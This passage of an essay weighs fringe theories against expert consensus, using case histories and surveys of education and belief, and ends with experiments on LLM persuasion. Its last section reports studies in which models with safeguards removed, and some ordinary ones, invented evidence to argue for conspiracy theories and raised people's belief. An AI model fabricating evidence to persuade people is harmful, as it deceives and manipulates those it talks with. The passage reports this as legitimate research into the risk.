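The matching coastlines were weaker evidence for continental drift than they seemed. In 1933 the German engineer Ott Hilgenberg explained the same fit by proposing that the Earth had once been much smaller and had expanded, splitting its continental shell. Geologists later abandoned that theory. Anyone who believed Wegener only because the shapes matched had no good reason to reject Hilgenberg. Wegener also thought surveys showed Greenland moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres.

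But a reader who looked beyond the United States would have found leading geologists who supported drift, whereas Velikovsky never had such expert support. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, contrasts the Americans' hostility with a much warmer reception in Europe. Drift's supporters included Holmes and Alexander du Toit, who had compared the rocks of South Africa and South America in detail. Even in America, the Harvard professor Reginald Daly defended drift, and in 1926 Chester Longwell wrote that it promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas" (quoted in Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*).

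There was a consensus against continental drift in America but not worldwide, and the refusal rule is unclear about cases where specialists are split. A fair estimate would have been perhaps one chance in four that drift was right. Nobody could have defended that exact number, but anyone who said one in a thousand was overconfident. Being wrong did ordinary readers almost no harm, because nothing they had to do depended on whether the continents had moved.

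### Bacteria and ulcers

Doctors used to blame stomach ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in samples of stomach lining, and the young doctor Barry Marshall joined him two years later. They found the bacteria in every patient they examined who had an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach. A conference turned down Marshall's report, but he presented it in Brussels soon afterwards. *Delayed Gratification*, a history of the discovery, recounts that microbiologists then began looking for the bacteria themselves, while many stomach specialists called his theory preposterous.

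Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984 and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but he did not get an ulcer, despite the title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. His experiment showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but some doubt that they caused ulcers was still reasonable. They might simply have thrived in patients who already had ulcers, and most people who carry them never get one. Weintraub tells the popular version of the story, in which the medical elite did not want to hear that they were wrong.

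Trials of antibiotics settled the question. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers came back within a year in 8% of patients who took antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, and in 86% of those who took only the acid-reducing drug. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. Marshall and Warren shared the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Alexander approves of doctors who wait for a long series of trials, but in this case waiting harmed patients. For about ten years, many who could have been cured kept taking drugs that worked only while they took them. The delay would have been shorter if more specialists had run the trials sooner. A patient in 1985 could have asked his doctor whether anyone was running one.

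### People in the Americas before Clovis

For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists thought the first Americans were the people who, about 13,000 years ago, made the stone points named after Clovis, New Mexico. Tom Dillehay's excavations at Monte Verde in Chile, which began in the 1970s, uncovered wooden tools, a hearth and footprints about 14,500 years old. Many archaeologists doubted the date until a group that included sceptics visited in 1997 and found no reason to reject it, according to Live Science's *Monte Verde, one of the earliest Indigenous sites in South America*. Hancock likes this story because it shows archaeologists clinging to a mistaken date.

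Monte Verde's age is now disputed. In March 2026, Surovell and his colleagues argued in *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization* that the site is only 4,200 to 8,200 years old. They reported that a layer of volcanic ash about 11,000 years old lies beneath the remains. Critics replied that the team had sampled ground around the site, where the geology is different. They also pointed to a mastodon tusk tool and a wooden lance that laboratories had dated directly to 14,500 years ago, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New study challenges a site that's key* (2026). Surovell's team thinks a stream may have mixed old wood into younger ground. If so, the dates could be accurate and still give the wrong age for the settlement, as happened with the soil at Gunung Padang.

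In September two groups published defences of the older date, and Dillehay said that nobody working at Monte Verde since 1977 had seen the ash layer. Surovell told the Cyprus Mail (*Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile*, 2026) that he had seen no criticism that undermined his central conclusions, and that independent researchers should study the site further.

The broader claim no longer depends on Monte Verde. David Meltzer, who led the 1997 visit, says the overall story won't change even if Surovell is right, because archaeologists have found other early sites, including Cooper's Ferry in Idaho. The oldest candidate is a set of human footprints at White Sands, New Mexico. A new study, described in the University of Arizona's *Footprints in the (white) sand*, dated the footprints to between 23,500 and 21,700 years ago, using up to 75,000 pollen grains per sample.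 Some researchers still dispute dates this early. Lrytas' *Šimtmečio ginčas tęsiasi* (2026) reports a genetic study that found the ancestors of today's Indigenous peoples arrived no earlier than 21,000 years ago, but did not rule out earlier arrivals by other people.

A reader who accepted the Clovis-first theory in 1980 was probably wrong by thousands of years about when people reached the Americas. But other archaeologists corrected the error, and they found evidence of earlier hunter-gatherers, not a lost civilization.

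### The warning about ozone

Unlike a theory about the past, a warning can't always wait for better evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects hazards on which governments acted late. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to 1974.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, pointed out in *Nature* that nothing in the lower air breaks down CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the product then reacts with a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of molecules of ozone,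 which shields life from ultraviolet light.

Other scientists could check each step, and within a few years balloon instruments had found chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The size of the danger was much less certain. American scientific panels estimated eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2% to 4% in 1984. A non-expert who followed those reports would reasonably have become less worried. Then in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey announced that spring ozone above its station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because none had included the reactions that take place on ice clouds in the polar winter.

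Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone and right about how, but nobody foresaw where the damage would be worst. The 1987 ozone treaty limited CFCs despite years of objections from manufacturers.

### Seventeen forecasts of warming

In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked how well older climate models had predicted global temperature. They searched the literature for early projections that gave both future warming and the greenhouse gas levels behind it, then added later ones from the IPCC, for a total of 17 published between 1970 and 2007. Because they looked for all projections of this kind, not just the memorable ones, their result is less prone to selection effects than a list of famous prophecies.

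Ten of the 17 climate forecasts matched the warming that followed, while four predicted too much and three too little, according to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics. But each forecast combined a modeller's guess about future emissions with a model's calculation of the warming they would cause. To test the calculation alone, Hausfather and colleagues compared predicted and observed warming per unit of "forcing", the extra energy that gases and other influences trap in the climate system. If a model predicted 0.6°C of warming from one unit of forcing but only 0.7 units occurred, the observed warming should be compared with 0.42°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

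Adjusting a climate forecast after the event differs from defending Ehrlich's famines as "premature", though the two can look alike. The published models already specified the relation between forcing and warming, and the adjustment could have shown that a seemingly accurate forecast was wrong. A famous 1988 projection by James Hansen's team ran too hot mainly because it assumed more methane and CFCs than the world went on to emit. Emissions were lower partly because of the treaty to protect the ozone layer.

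The test is weaker than 17 separate successes would be, because the models share much of the same physics and the measured forcing is uncertain. The blog RealClimate (2019), which the paper's co-author Gavin Schmidt helped found, said the result should raise confidence in current models but that real uncertainty remains about how sensitive the climate is.

According to the IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, the list includes projections by William Nordhaus, who criticised *The Limits to Growth*, and by Stephen Schneider, Ehrlich's partner in the second bet.

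### Could anyone have told at the time?

Isaac Asimov thought he could tell theorists like Wegener from theorists like Velikovsky by asking whether they belonged to the profession. He called insiders who break with their field endoheretics and outsiders exoheretics, and he claimed that exoheretics are never right. In *Some Should Not Be Heard*, a *Harvard Crimson* review, Wasserman (1977) objected that nobody takes exoheretics seriously enough to find out. The sociologist Norman Storer gave a better reason for ignoring them, arguing that scientists would waste too much time testing every claim from outside. Ignoring outsiders for this reason is a sound policy for scientists, but some of the claims they ignore may still be true.

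Wegener is an awkward case for Asimov, since he was a meteorologist telling geologists about their own subject. Unlike Velikovsky, he had eminent geologists who took up his theory and improved it. Two scientists credited Velikovsky with correct predictions but rejected his theory. Marshall, Dillehay, Molina and Rowland were all insiders, and so was Galileo, the outsiders' favourite example. Discover's *Being a Heretic is Hard Work* says that he understood the orthodoxy of his time better than anyone. Readers could have seen this difference while the disputes were still going on.

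Readers at the time could also see whether a theory had been published in journals, but this is a less reliable sign. Two journals turned down Morley's paper on the magnetic stripes, an important idea in geology that proved right, while another published the claim that there was a pyramid at Gunung Padang. Peter Duesberg was an insider who published in journals, and he was wrong about AIDS. An unorthodox theory with neither insider support nor journal publication is unlikely to be true, but having both doesn't make it true.

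The best way to tell a sound theory from a mistaken one is a new test that the theory could fail. Marshall's theory had one almost at once, because doctors could give patients antibiotics and see whether the ulcers came back. The chemists' warning had one too. Velikovsky also made predictions, but he would not concede that the one about hydrocarbons on Venus had failed. Continental drift got its decisive test only in the 1960s, so a reader in 1930, the year Wegener died, couldn't have told it from a mistaken theory by such a test alone.

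Another possible test is the strength of the consensus. The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a claim is safe if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community of scientists would call it a fact. He says that no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned. He considers one possible exception, the belief that the continents stay put, and concludes that it never met the standard. That seems right, given the dissent of Holmes and du Toit, but nobody polled geologists in 1930. A historian who has to estimate the percentage afterwards can easily decide that a consensus which collapsed was never strong enough.

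### Counting false alarms

People tell the stories of Wegener and Marshall because their theories were eventually accepted, so both men are as unrepresentative as Velikovsky. Comparing the two lists shows that specialists sometimes reject true theories, but not how often.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged examples of governments restricting things that turned out to be harmless, a mistake that critics often attribute to precautionary regulation. The examples came from published work and interviews with experts on regulation. The researchers judged that only four were genuine false alarms.

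The study tested whether 88 cases that somebody had already called false alarms deserved the label, so its four in 88, or under 5%, isn't the rate at which warnings prove false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the study's criteria were questionable and that it counted many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner later acknowledged in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the European agency's collection has the opposite bias, since most of its cases are warnings that governments should have acted on.

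To get a true rate, someone would have to list the warnings or theories before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them. Hausfather and colleagues could come close to this because climate projections are published in journals with dates and numbers. It would be far harder with unorthodox theories, many of which never found a publisher.

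## Surveys of education, intelligence and fringe belief

Surveys usually find that people with more education hold somewhat fewer fringe beliefs, though there are important exceptions. The stories of Ellenberger, Justice Stevens and President Mbeki, taken alone, might suggest that education doesn't protect people against fringe theories, or even makes them easier to fool, but surveys also count the educated people whom no such theory persuaded.

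Few pollsters have asked about Velikovsky or the Earl of Oxford. Most research covers conspiracy theories, which explain events as the result of a secret plot, and paranormal beliefs such as telepathy. These overlap with fringe theories, but a theory like Hancock's needn't involve a plot or anything supernatural.

### A small negative correlation

*The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* describes a survey in 20 countries. Respondents rated 11 conspiracy theories, on subjects including AIDS, COVID-19 and the 9/11 attacks, from "definitely" not true to "definitely" true. Wherever education made a clear difference, more educated people believed the theories less. However, the researchers had no data on household income, so they couldn't separate the effect of schooling from that of income.

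In 2017 the Dutch psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen proposed an explanation, which *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* summarises as a chain. Less education leads to less analytic thinking, then to belief in simple solutions, which makes conspiracy theories attractive. If this is right, the link between education and belief should weaken among people who think equally analytically. In van Prooijen's data, analytic thinking and belief in simple solutions did account for part of the link. But the same result would appear if analytic children stayed in school longer. *Narcissistic susceptibility to conspiracy beliefs exaggerated by education, reduced by cognitive reflection* cites research finding that schooling does raise cognitive ability, which lends some support to van Prooijen's explanation. The paper itself found that narcissism was more strongly associated with conspiracy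 beliefs among better educated people.

Psychologists often measure analytic thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a systematic review, lists several studies in which people who did well on such puzzles, or on tests of scientific reasoning or critical thinking, believed fewer conspiracy theories. Intelligence seems to matter too. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, another review, describes a study in which cognitive ability predicted disbelief in conspiracies and the paranormal better than a measure of how much people valued being rational.

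These differences are real but modest. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (2026) found a correlation of −0.20 between general knowledge and belief in unverified conspiracies, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 44% of people with above-average knowledge would have above-average belief, compared with 56% of people with below-average knowledge. General knowledge is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone believes any of these theories.

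The same researchers also asked about conspiracies that really happened, and found no clear relation between general knowledge and belief in them. People who believed in the unverified conspiracies usually believed in the verified ones too (the correlation was 0.70), so much of what a conspiracy questionnaire measures is a general readiness to believe or disbelieve such claims. The researchers also measured how well each person told the two kinds apart, with a score that is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates the real conspiracies higher. The average was only 0.61, though more knowledgeable people scored higher (the correlation was 0.32). This result is more relevant to Alexander's argument than the usual surveys are, because he wanted to know whether finding a claim convincing is a sign that it is true.

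A theory's plausibility may matter as well. According to *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, Hattersley and colleagues had a pilot group rate conspiracy theories for plausibility. People who did well on the puzzles were less likely to believe the implausible theories, but puzzle scores had no significant link to belief in the plausible ones. This is worrying, because a theory like Velikovsky's converts people by seeming plausible. But plausible theories are presumably true more often, so we shouldn't expect a good reasoner to reject them all.

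Belief in conspiracy theories is associated with intuitive rather than analytic thinking. This is puzzling because, as Van Prooijen and Douglas point out in *Belief in conspiracy theories*, many of these theories come with elaborate arguments, which one would expect to attract analytic people. People who think the Moon landings were faked analyse the movement of the flag in airless conditions, and those who blame the US government for 9/11 discuss the temperature at which steel melts. One possible explanation is that most believers have never studied the arguments. A person can suspect the government on general grounds and tell a pollster that 9/11 was an inside job without having read anything about steel.

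### Subjects that divide educated people

On some subjects, more educated people disagree with each other more than less educated people do. The best-known evidence comes from a study of climate change, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which tested the common idea that the public worries too little about the climate because it doesn't understand the science. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10 and answered basic physics and biology questions and mathematical word problems.

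People who did better on the tests were very slightly less worried, the opposite of what the common idea implies. The correlation with worry was −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers.

Values mattered much more than test scores. The researchers asked people how far they favoured social hierarchy over equality, and individual freedom over collective responsibility. Those who favoured both hierarchy and individualism rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average, while those at the opposite end rated it at 7.4. Higher test scores went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical one (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people best equipped to understand the evidence. The gap also widened with test scores for nuclear power.

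Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how his friends and colleagues treat him. The researchers imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about global warming, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Each would do better socially by agreeing with the people around him, and someone good at reasoning is also good at finding evidence for what his group already thinks. They called this interpretation provisional and wanted experiments to test it, which researchers have since run.

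The effect in this study was much smaller than people sometimes imply when they cite it as evidence that knowledge makes people stupid about politics. A correlation of −0.12 means that test scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern within the hierarchical group. The two groups differed by more than four points whatever their scores. A rating of "risk" also mixes facts with values, since two people who expect the same warming can disagree about how bad it would be.

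Educated people can also be better informed on average, yet more divided. *Understanding factual belief polarization* notes that highly educated people reject the scientific consensus on climate change less often than others, but their views on it follow their politics most closely. Suppose, for example, that 40% of conservatives and 30% of liberals reject the consensus among the less educated, compared with 45% of conservatives and 5% of liberals among the more educated. If each group has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, rejection falls from 35% to 25% with education, while the gap between conservatives and liberals grows from 10 points to 40.

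The pattern extends beyond climate change. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* reports that on stem cell research, too, the gap between American liberals and conservatives widens with education. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* adds genetic testing and nanotechnology. *Contested science* reports that Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found more division on climate change than on nanotechnology, and its own participants showed the same difference. That fits Kahan's account, because few Americans would lose a friend over their views on nanotechnology.

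Politics can affect conspiracy beliefs in the same way, but studies conflict. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* cites a study by Miller and colleagues in which conservatives who knew more about politics were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories that suited their side. It also cites a study by Berinsky in which people who knew more about politics believed fewer political conspiracies.

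For most theories about ancient history, the first pattern, in which education goes with slightly less belief, seems the better guide, because political parties don't take positions on questions like the date of the Sphinx. But a belief can matter to someone's friends without dividing Republicans from Democrats, as it must have in the student societies that promoted Velikovsky.

### Polls on Atlantis and ancient aliens

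Chapman University in California ran the most widely quoted American polls on lost civilizations. In its *Paranormal Beliefs* (2016), 39.6% of respondents agreed that "ancient, advanced civilizations, such as Atlantis, once existed", and 27.0% agreed that aliens visited Earth in the ancient past. These figures rose to 55.0% and 35.0% in *Paranormal America 2017* (2017), and to 56.9% and 41.4% in *Paranormal America 2018* (2018). The 2018 report concluded that the country was becoming "more paranormal".

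That conclusion is doubtful. GfK carried out the 2016 survey and SSRS the 2017 one, so the largest jump came when the pollster changed. Colavito's *Chapman University Survey Finds Astonishing Levels of Belief in Ancient Astronauts* reports that only 29% of the 2016 respondents disagreed about Atlantis and 40.7% disagreed about ancient aliens, while about a third were undecided on each. Among people who gave an opinion in 2016, 58% believed in the lost civilization and 40% in the aliens, which almost exactly matches the 2018 figures. If the later questionnaires also pushed undecided people to choose, most of the rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind.

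Gallup's polls don't show a general rise either. *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S.* (Yi and Hogenboom-Jones, 2025) reports a May 2025 poll on eight paranormal beliefs, none of them about Atlantis or ancient aliens. Five were about as common as in 2001, and the other three had become less common.

The wording is also ambiguous. A respondent thinking of Egypt or the Maya could agree that advanced ancient civilizations once existed. Even one thinking of Atlantis may have meant only that Plato's story had some basis in a real flood. Dibble's statement that about half of Americans believe in a lost civilization may therefore be right if it includes vague beliefs, but the figure may be far too high for belief in Hancock's theory.

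Chapman's summaries do not break these two beliefs down by education, but they do list the characteristics associated with holding more of the seven paranormal beliefs in the survey. In 2016 lower education had the smallest effect of the characteristics listed. In 2017 the researchers tested education again and did not list it, although they did list lower income. Chapman's 2025 questionnaire, set out by Rapoport, Kline and Enterline (2025) in *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*, no longer asked about Atlantis or ancient aliens.

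Other pollsters also report related beliefs by education. Gallup's 2025 poll classed 38% of Americans without a college degree and 28% of graduates as open to the paranormal, which in practice meant believing in at least three of the eight phenomena. The poll found no meaningful differences by party. The market research company CivicScience found that a third of people who had started but not finished college believed that aliens had visited Earth, compared with a quarter of those with a graduate degree. Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans in July 2026 thought some UFOs had been alien spacecraft, and that graduates were among the most sceptical groups.

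Graduates are somewhat more than a third of American adults, so by Gallup's figures they make up about three in ten of the people who are open to the paranormal, even with the ten-point gap.

Small changes in a question can also change people's answers about aliens. YouGov's *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth* reports that 47% of 1,114 adults surveyed in November 2025 thought aliens had definitely or probably visited at some point, while 30% thought UFOs were probably alien ships or life forms. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe in the visits in YouGov's poll, but were among the most sceptical about UFOs in Gallup's 2026 poll.

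### Who has heard the argument

None of these surveys shows that education itself protects people from false theories. Chapman's 2017 result, in which income mattered and education did not, illustrates how hard it is to separate schooling from the advantages that go with it.

Pollsters also ask about one-sentence claims, while Alexander's rule is about long arguments by gifted writers. A reader might tell a pollster that he doesn't believe in Atlantis and then find, like Nathan Robinson watching Joe Rogan's programme, that he can't answer somebody who does. Pollsters don't ask whether respondents have read a book or watched a series in favour of the theory, so they can't separate someone who studied Hancock's case and rejected it from someone who has never heard of him. To learn how persuasive the case is to educated people, one would need to know how many of those who read it were convinced.

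A survey can even make knowledge look harmful, because knowledgeable people hear more false claims. *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings* reviews surveys of teachers about myths about the brain, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of it. In three of the surveys, covering nearly 4,000 teachers in Europe and Latin America, the prevalence of such myths was between 51% and 58%. In one of these three, of 242 British and Dutch teachers, those with more general knowledge about the brain tended to believe more of the myths. A likely reason is that teachers who are interested in the brain read more about it, and much of what they read is wrong.

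Training in science doesn't rule out odd beliefs either. *Is There a Limit to Resemblances?* mentions an English survey of 50 trainee science teachers in which nearly a third believed in ghosts and a quarter in the healing power of crystals. With so few people surveyed, the true share of such trainees who believe in ghosts could plausibly be from about 20% to 46%.

Hearing the argument probably matters most for beliefs like doubt about Shakespeare's authorship. The 2007 poll of professors covered specialists, but there may be no good survey of lawyers, doctors or other educated people who have considered the question. The five Supreme Court justices who openly questioned his authorship show that a first-rate legal education doesn't prevent doubt. But we know of them because they spoke up, so their example doesn't show whether judges doubt his authorship more often than less educated people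 do.

If they do, that still wouldn't show that judges are easier to persuade. Suppose that 40% of graduates and 10% of everyone else have come across a detailed case for the Earl of Oxford, and that it convinces 5% of those graduates and 10% of the others. Then 2% of all graduates and 1% of everyone else would be Oxfordians. Graduates would be twice as likely to hold the belief, even though they were half as likely to be convinced by the case.

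## Experiments on reasoning skill and persuasion

A survey can show that educated people disagree about climate change, but not whether being better at weighing evidence would reduce that disagreement. One way to study this is to give everyone the same numbers and change only what the numbers are about. Dan Kahan's group, which ran the climate survey, did this with a small table.

### Skin cream and gun control

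In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013), some participants saw the results of a trial of a new skin cream for rashes and had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better than patients who didn't. Here is a similar problem, with invented numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
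| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use the cream | 80 | 20 |

The patients did better without the cream. Of the 100 who didn't use it, 80 got better (80%), compared with 200 of the 300 who used it (67%). The cream can seem to work because 200 is the biggest number in the table and twice the number beside it, but the two groups are different sizes, so the comparison has to use percentages.

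Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of these participants, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban had worked and sometimes that it had backfired. The arithmetic was the same in every version, so if liberals and conservatives gave different answers about guns but not about skin cream, the reason had to be their politics.

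Kahan and colleagues were testing their explanation of the climate survey results, that people reason in ways that protect their standing in their own group. If that is right, people who are good with numbers should be as divided over guns as other people, or more so.

Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream version. On the gun version, answers were less accurate overall and split along political lines, most widely among the people with the best number skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively. The likely explanation is that people who like the tempting answer stop there, while people who dislike it look again and work out the percentages. Looking again helps only those who can do the calculation, so the gap between the two sides is wider among skilled people.

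This "motivated numeracy" would be a problem for educated readers of fringe books, because a reader who had come to like a theory would use his intelligence to find faults in the critics' arguments and would accept the author's arithmetic without checking it.

### What the replications found

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a sample large enough to detect the effect and an analysis plan fixed in advance. They did not reproduce the most striking part of the original result, that people with better number skills are more biased.

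Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, ran a version about immigration policy with 746 people in Western Europe. Participants did misread numbers that went against their political outlook, but those who were better with numbers were no more divided than the rest. Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, also reported that they had failed to reproduce Kahan's effect. In response, *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the Cultural Cognition website, which publishes work by Kahan's group, recommends asking whether the new result differs statistically from the old one, and what could explain the difference. That is sound advice, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, but it is less help against Persson and colleagues, whose study was designed to avoid that problem.

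There is fair evidence that people read numbers in a way that suits their politics, and much weaker evidence that skill makes them do it more. Some of the bias may not be misreading, since a participant can work out that the ban failed and still tick the answer her side would prefer, to show loyalty. The climate survey did find the widest gap among the most knowledgeable people, but that was a correlation. People had also been arguing about climate change for years, so the better informed had had more time to collect arguments for their side.

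These experiments are less relevant to most fringe theories than people often assume. Few readers of *Worlds in Collision* have a political stake in the orbit of Venus. For readers without such a stake, the skin-cream version is the better comparison, and number skills helped in that version.

### Talking believers out of a theory

An influential view in psychology is that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, so facts have little effect on believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts used in earlier studies had been too general. For example, one believer in a 9/11 conspiracy may care about the temperature of burning jet fuel and another about a building that fell without being hit by a plane, and a general leaflet can't answer both.

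They therefore asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory he believed and the evidence that had convinced him, and to rate his belief from 0 to 100. They gave his answers to GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, and instructed it to persuade him to stop believing the theory. The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and he rated his belief again. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

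Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so someone who began at 80 would typically have ended at about 64, still believing the theory but less firmly. According to the team's original figures, about a quarter of participants no longer believed their theory after the conversation.

The method works by conceding what is true in a claim and supplying what is missing. *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, an article for general readers by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, uses the claim that jet fuel can't melt steel, so the planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, then cites the American Institute of Steel Construction as saying that it burns hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength, which is enough to bring down a tower. The believer had a correct fact but lacked a second one, much like Hugo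 Meynell's readers, who had a sound argument about Egyptian dates but didn't know about the pottery.

A professional fact-checker hired to rate a set of the chatbot's claims judged 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study, which it had published in 2024. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary for the press, the researchers had screened participants differently from how their article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according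 to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

On 29 September, Costello and colleagues released the corrected data. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. They also report that the effect was still present two months later. The evidence for this comes from a smaller group, because only the first of the two experiments included that follow-up, with 748 participants after screening.

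Other experiments have tested whether the effect holds under different conditions. *Just the facts* tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most versions still reduced belief. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that belief fell even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special respect for computers. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Those who discussed it with a chatbot believed it less than the control groups did, and participants who had disliked Jews became more favourable towards them.

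A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to old theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on theories about events so recent that even investigators knew little. They recruited 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, one group talked to the chatbot, another read a sheet of 15 sourced facts, and a third discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot still reduced belief, although it sometimes had to say that nobody yet knew enough to decide.

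Of the groups in these studies, users of the chatbot's public website come closest to educated readers. The site drew more than 30,000 visitors after it opened in September 2024, though far fewer finished the conversation. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that more participants had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% hadn't changed and 17% were more certain. We can't infer from these percentages how educated believers in general would respond, because participants chose to visit a site that promised to debunk them, there was no control group, and some were probably joking. Dollman also tried the chatbot himself, on the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He found it evasive until he asked for the one piece of evidence most damaging to the theory, and he found that answer its most convincing.

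All this is evidence that many believers change their minds, at least partly, when somebody answers the point that convinced them. Leroy Ellenberger did so after his long talk with Jeremy Cherfas. Critics of fringe theories seldom answer that point. Astronomers who ridiculed Velikovsky's comet, and archaeologists who told Netflix that a century of research was against Hancock, did not address anyone's actual reason for believing.

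### Talking people into one

The same technique can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

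In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie. Arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, while arguments for it raised belief by 13.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model agreed and invented evidence, and he ended at 99%.

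This is directly relevant to Scott Alexander's remark about Bayes, because it measures how well false arguments persuade people compared with sound ones. The two sides' arguments persuaded the average participant about equally well, so a moderate change in his opinion was almost no evidence of which side was right.

Large changes in belief were more informative about which side the model had argued. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. If someone knows that a model has moved him by at least 40 points and that it was equally likely to have been assigned either side, the odds are 16 to 7, a bit better than two to one, that it was arguing against the theory. The truth has a real advantage, but a weak one compared with how sure such a person must feel.

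In the third experiment the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It lowered belief about as much as before, but when it argued for a theory it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about one conversation in seven it failed to make its assigned case, often because it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief still rose on average when the model's claims were mostly accurate. The model chose suggestive facts and left out their context, as the makers of *The Great Global Warming Swindle* did with the ice cores, so checking each claim won't reveal what is wrong with the argument.

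The fourth experiment compared four models from different companies. When told to promote the theories and allowed to make things up, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points.

Better-educated participants were slightly harder to move in either direction, but the difference was only 1.6 points. By comparison, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against was about 17 points among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, and about 39 among the easiest quarter. The small difference by education fits the small correlations between education and belief that surveys find.

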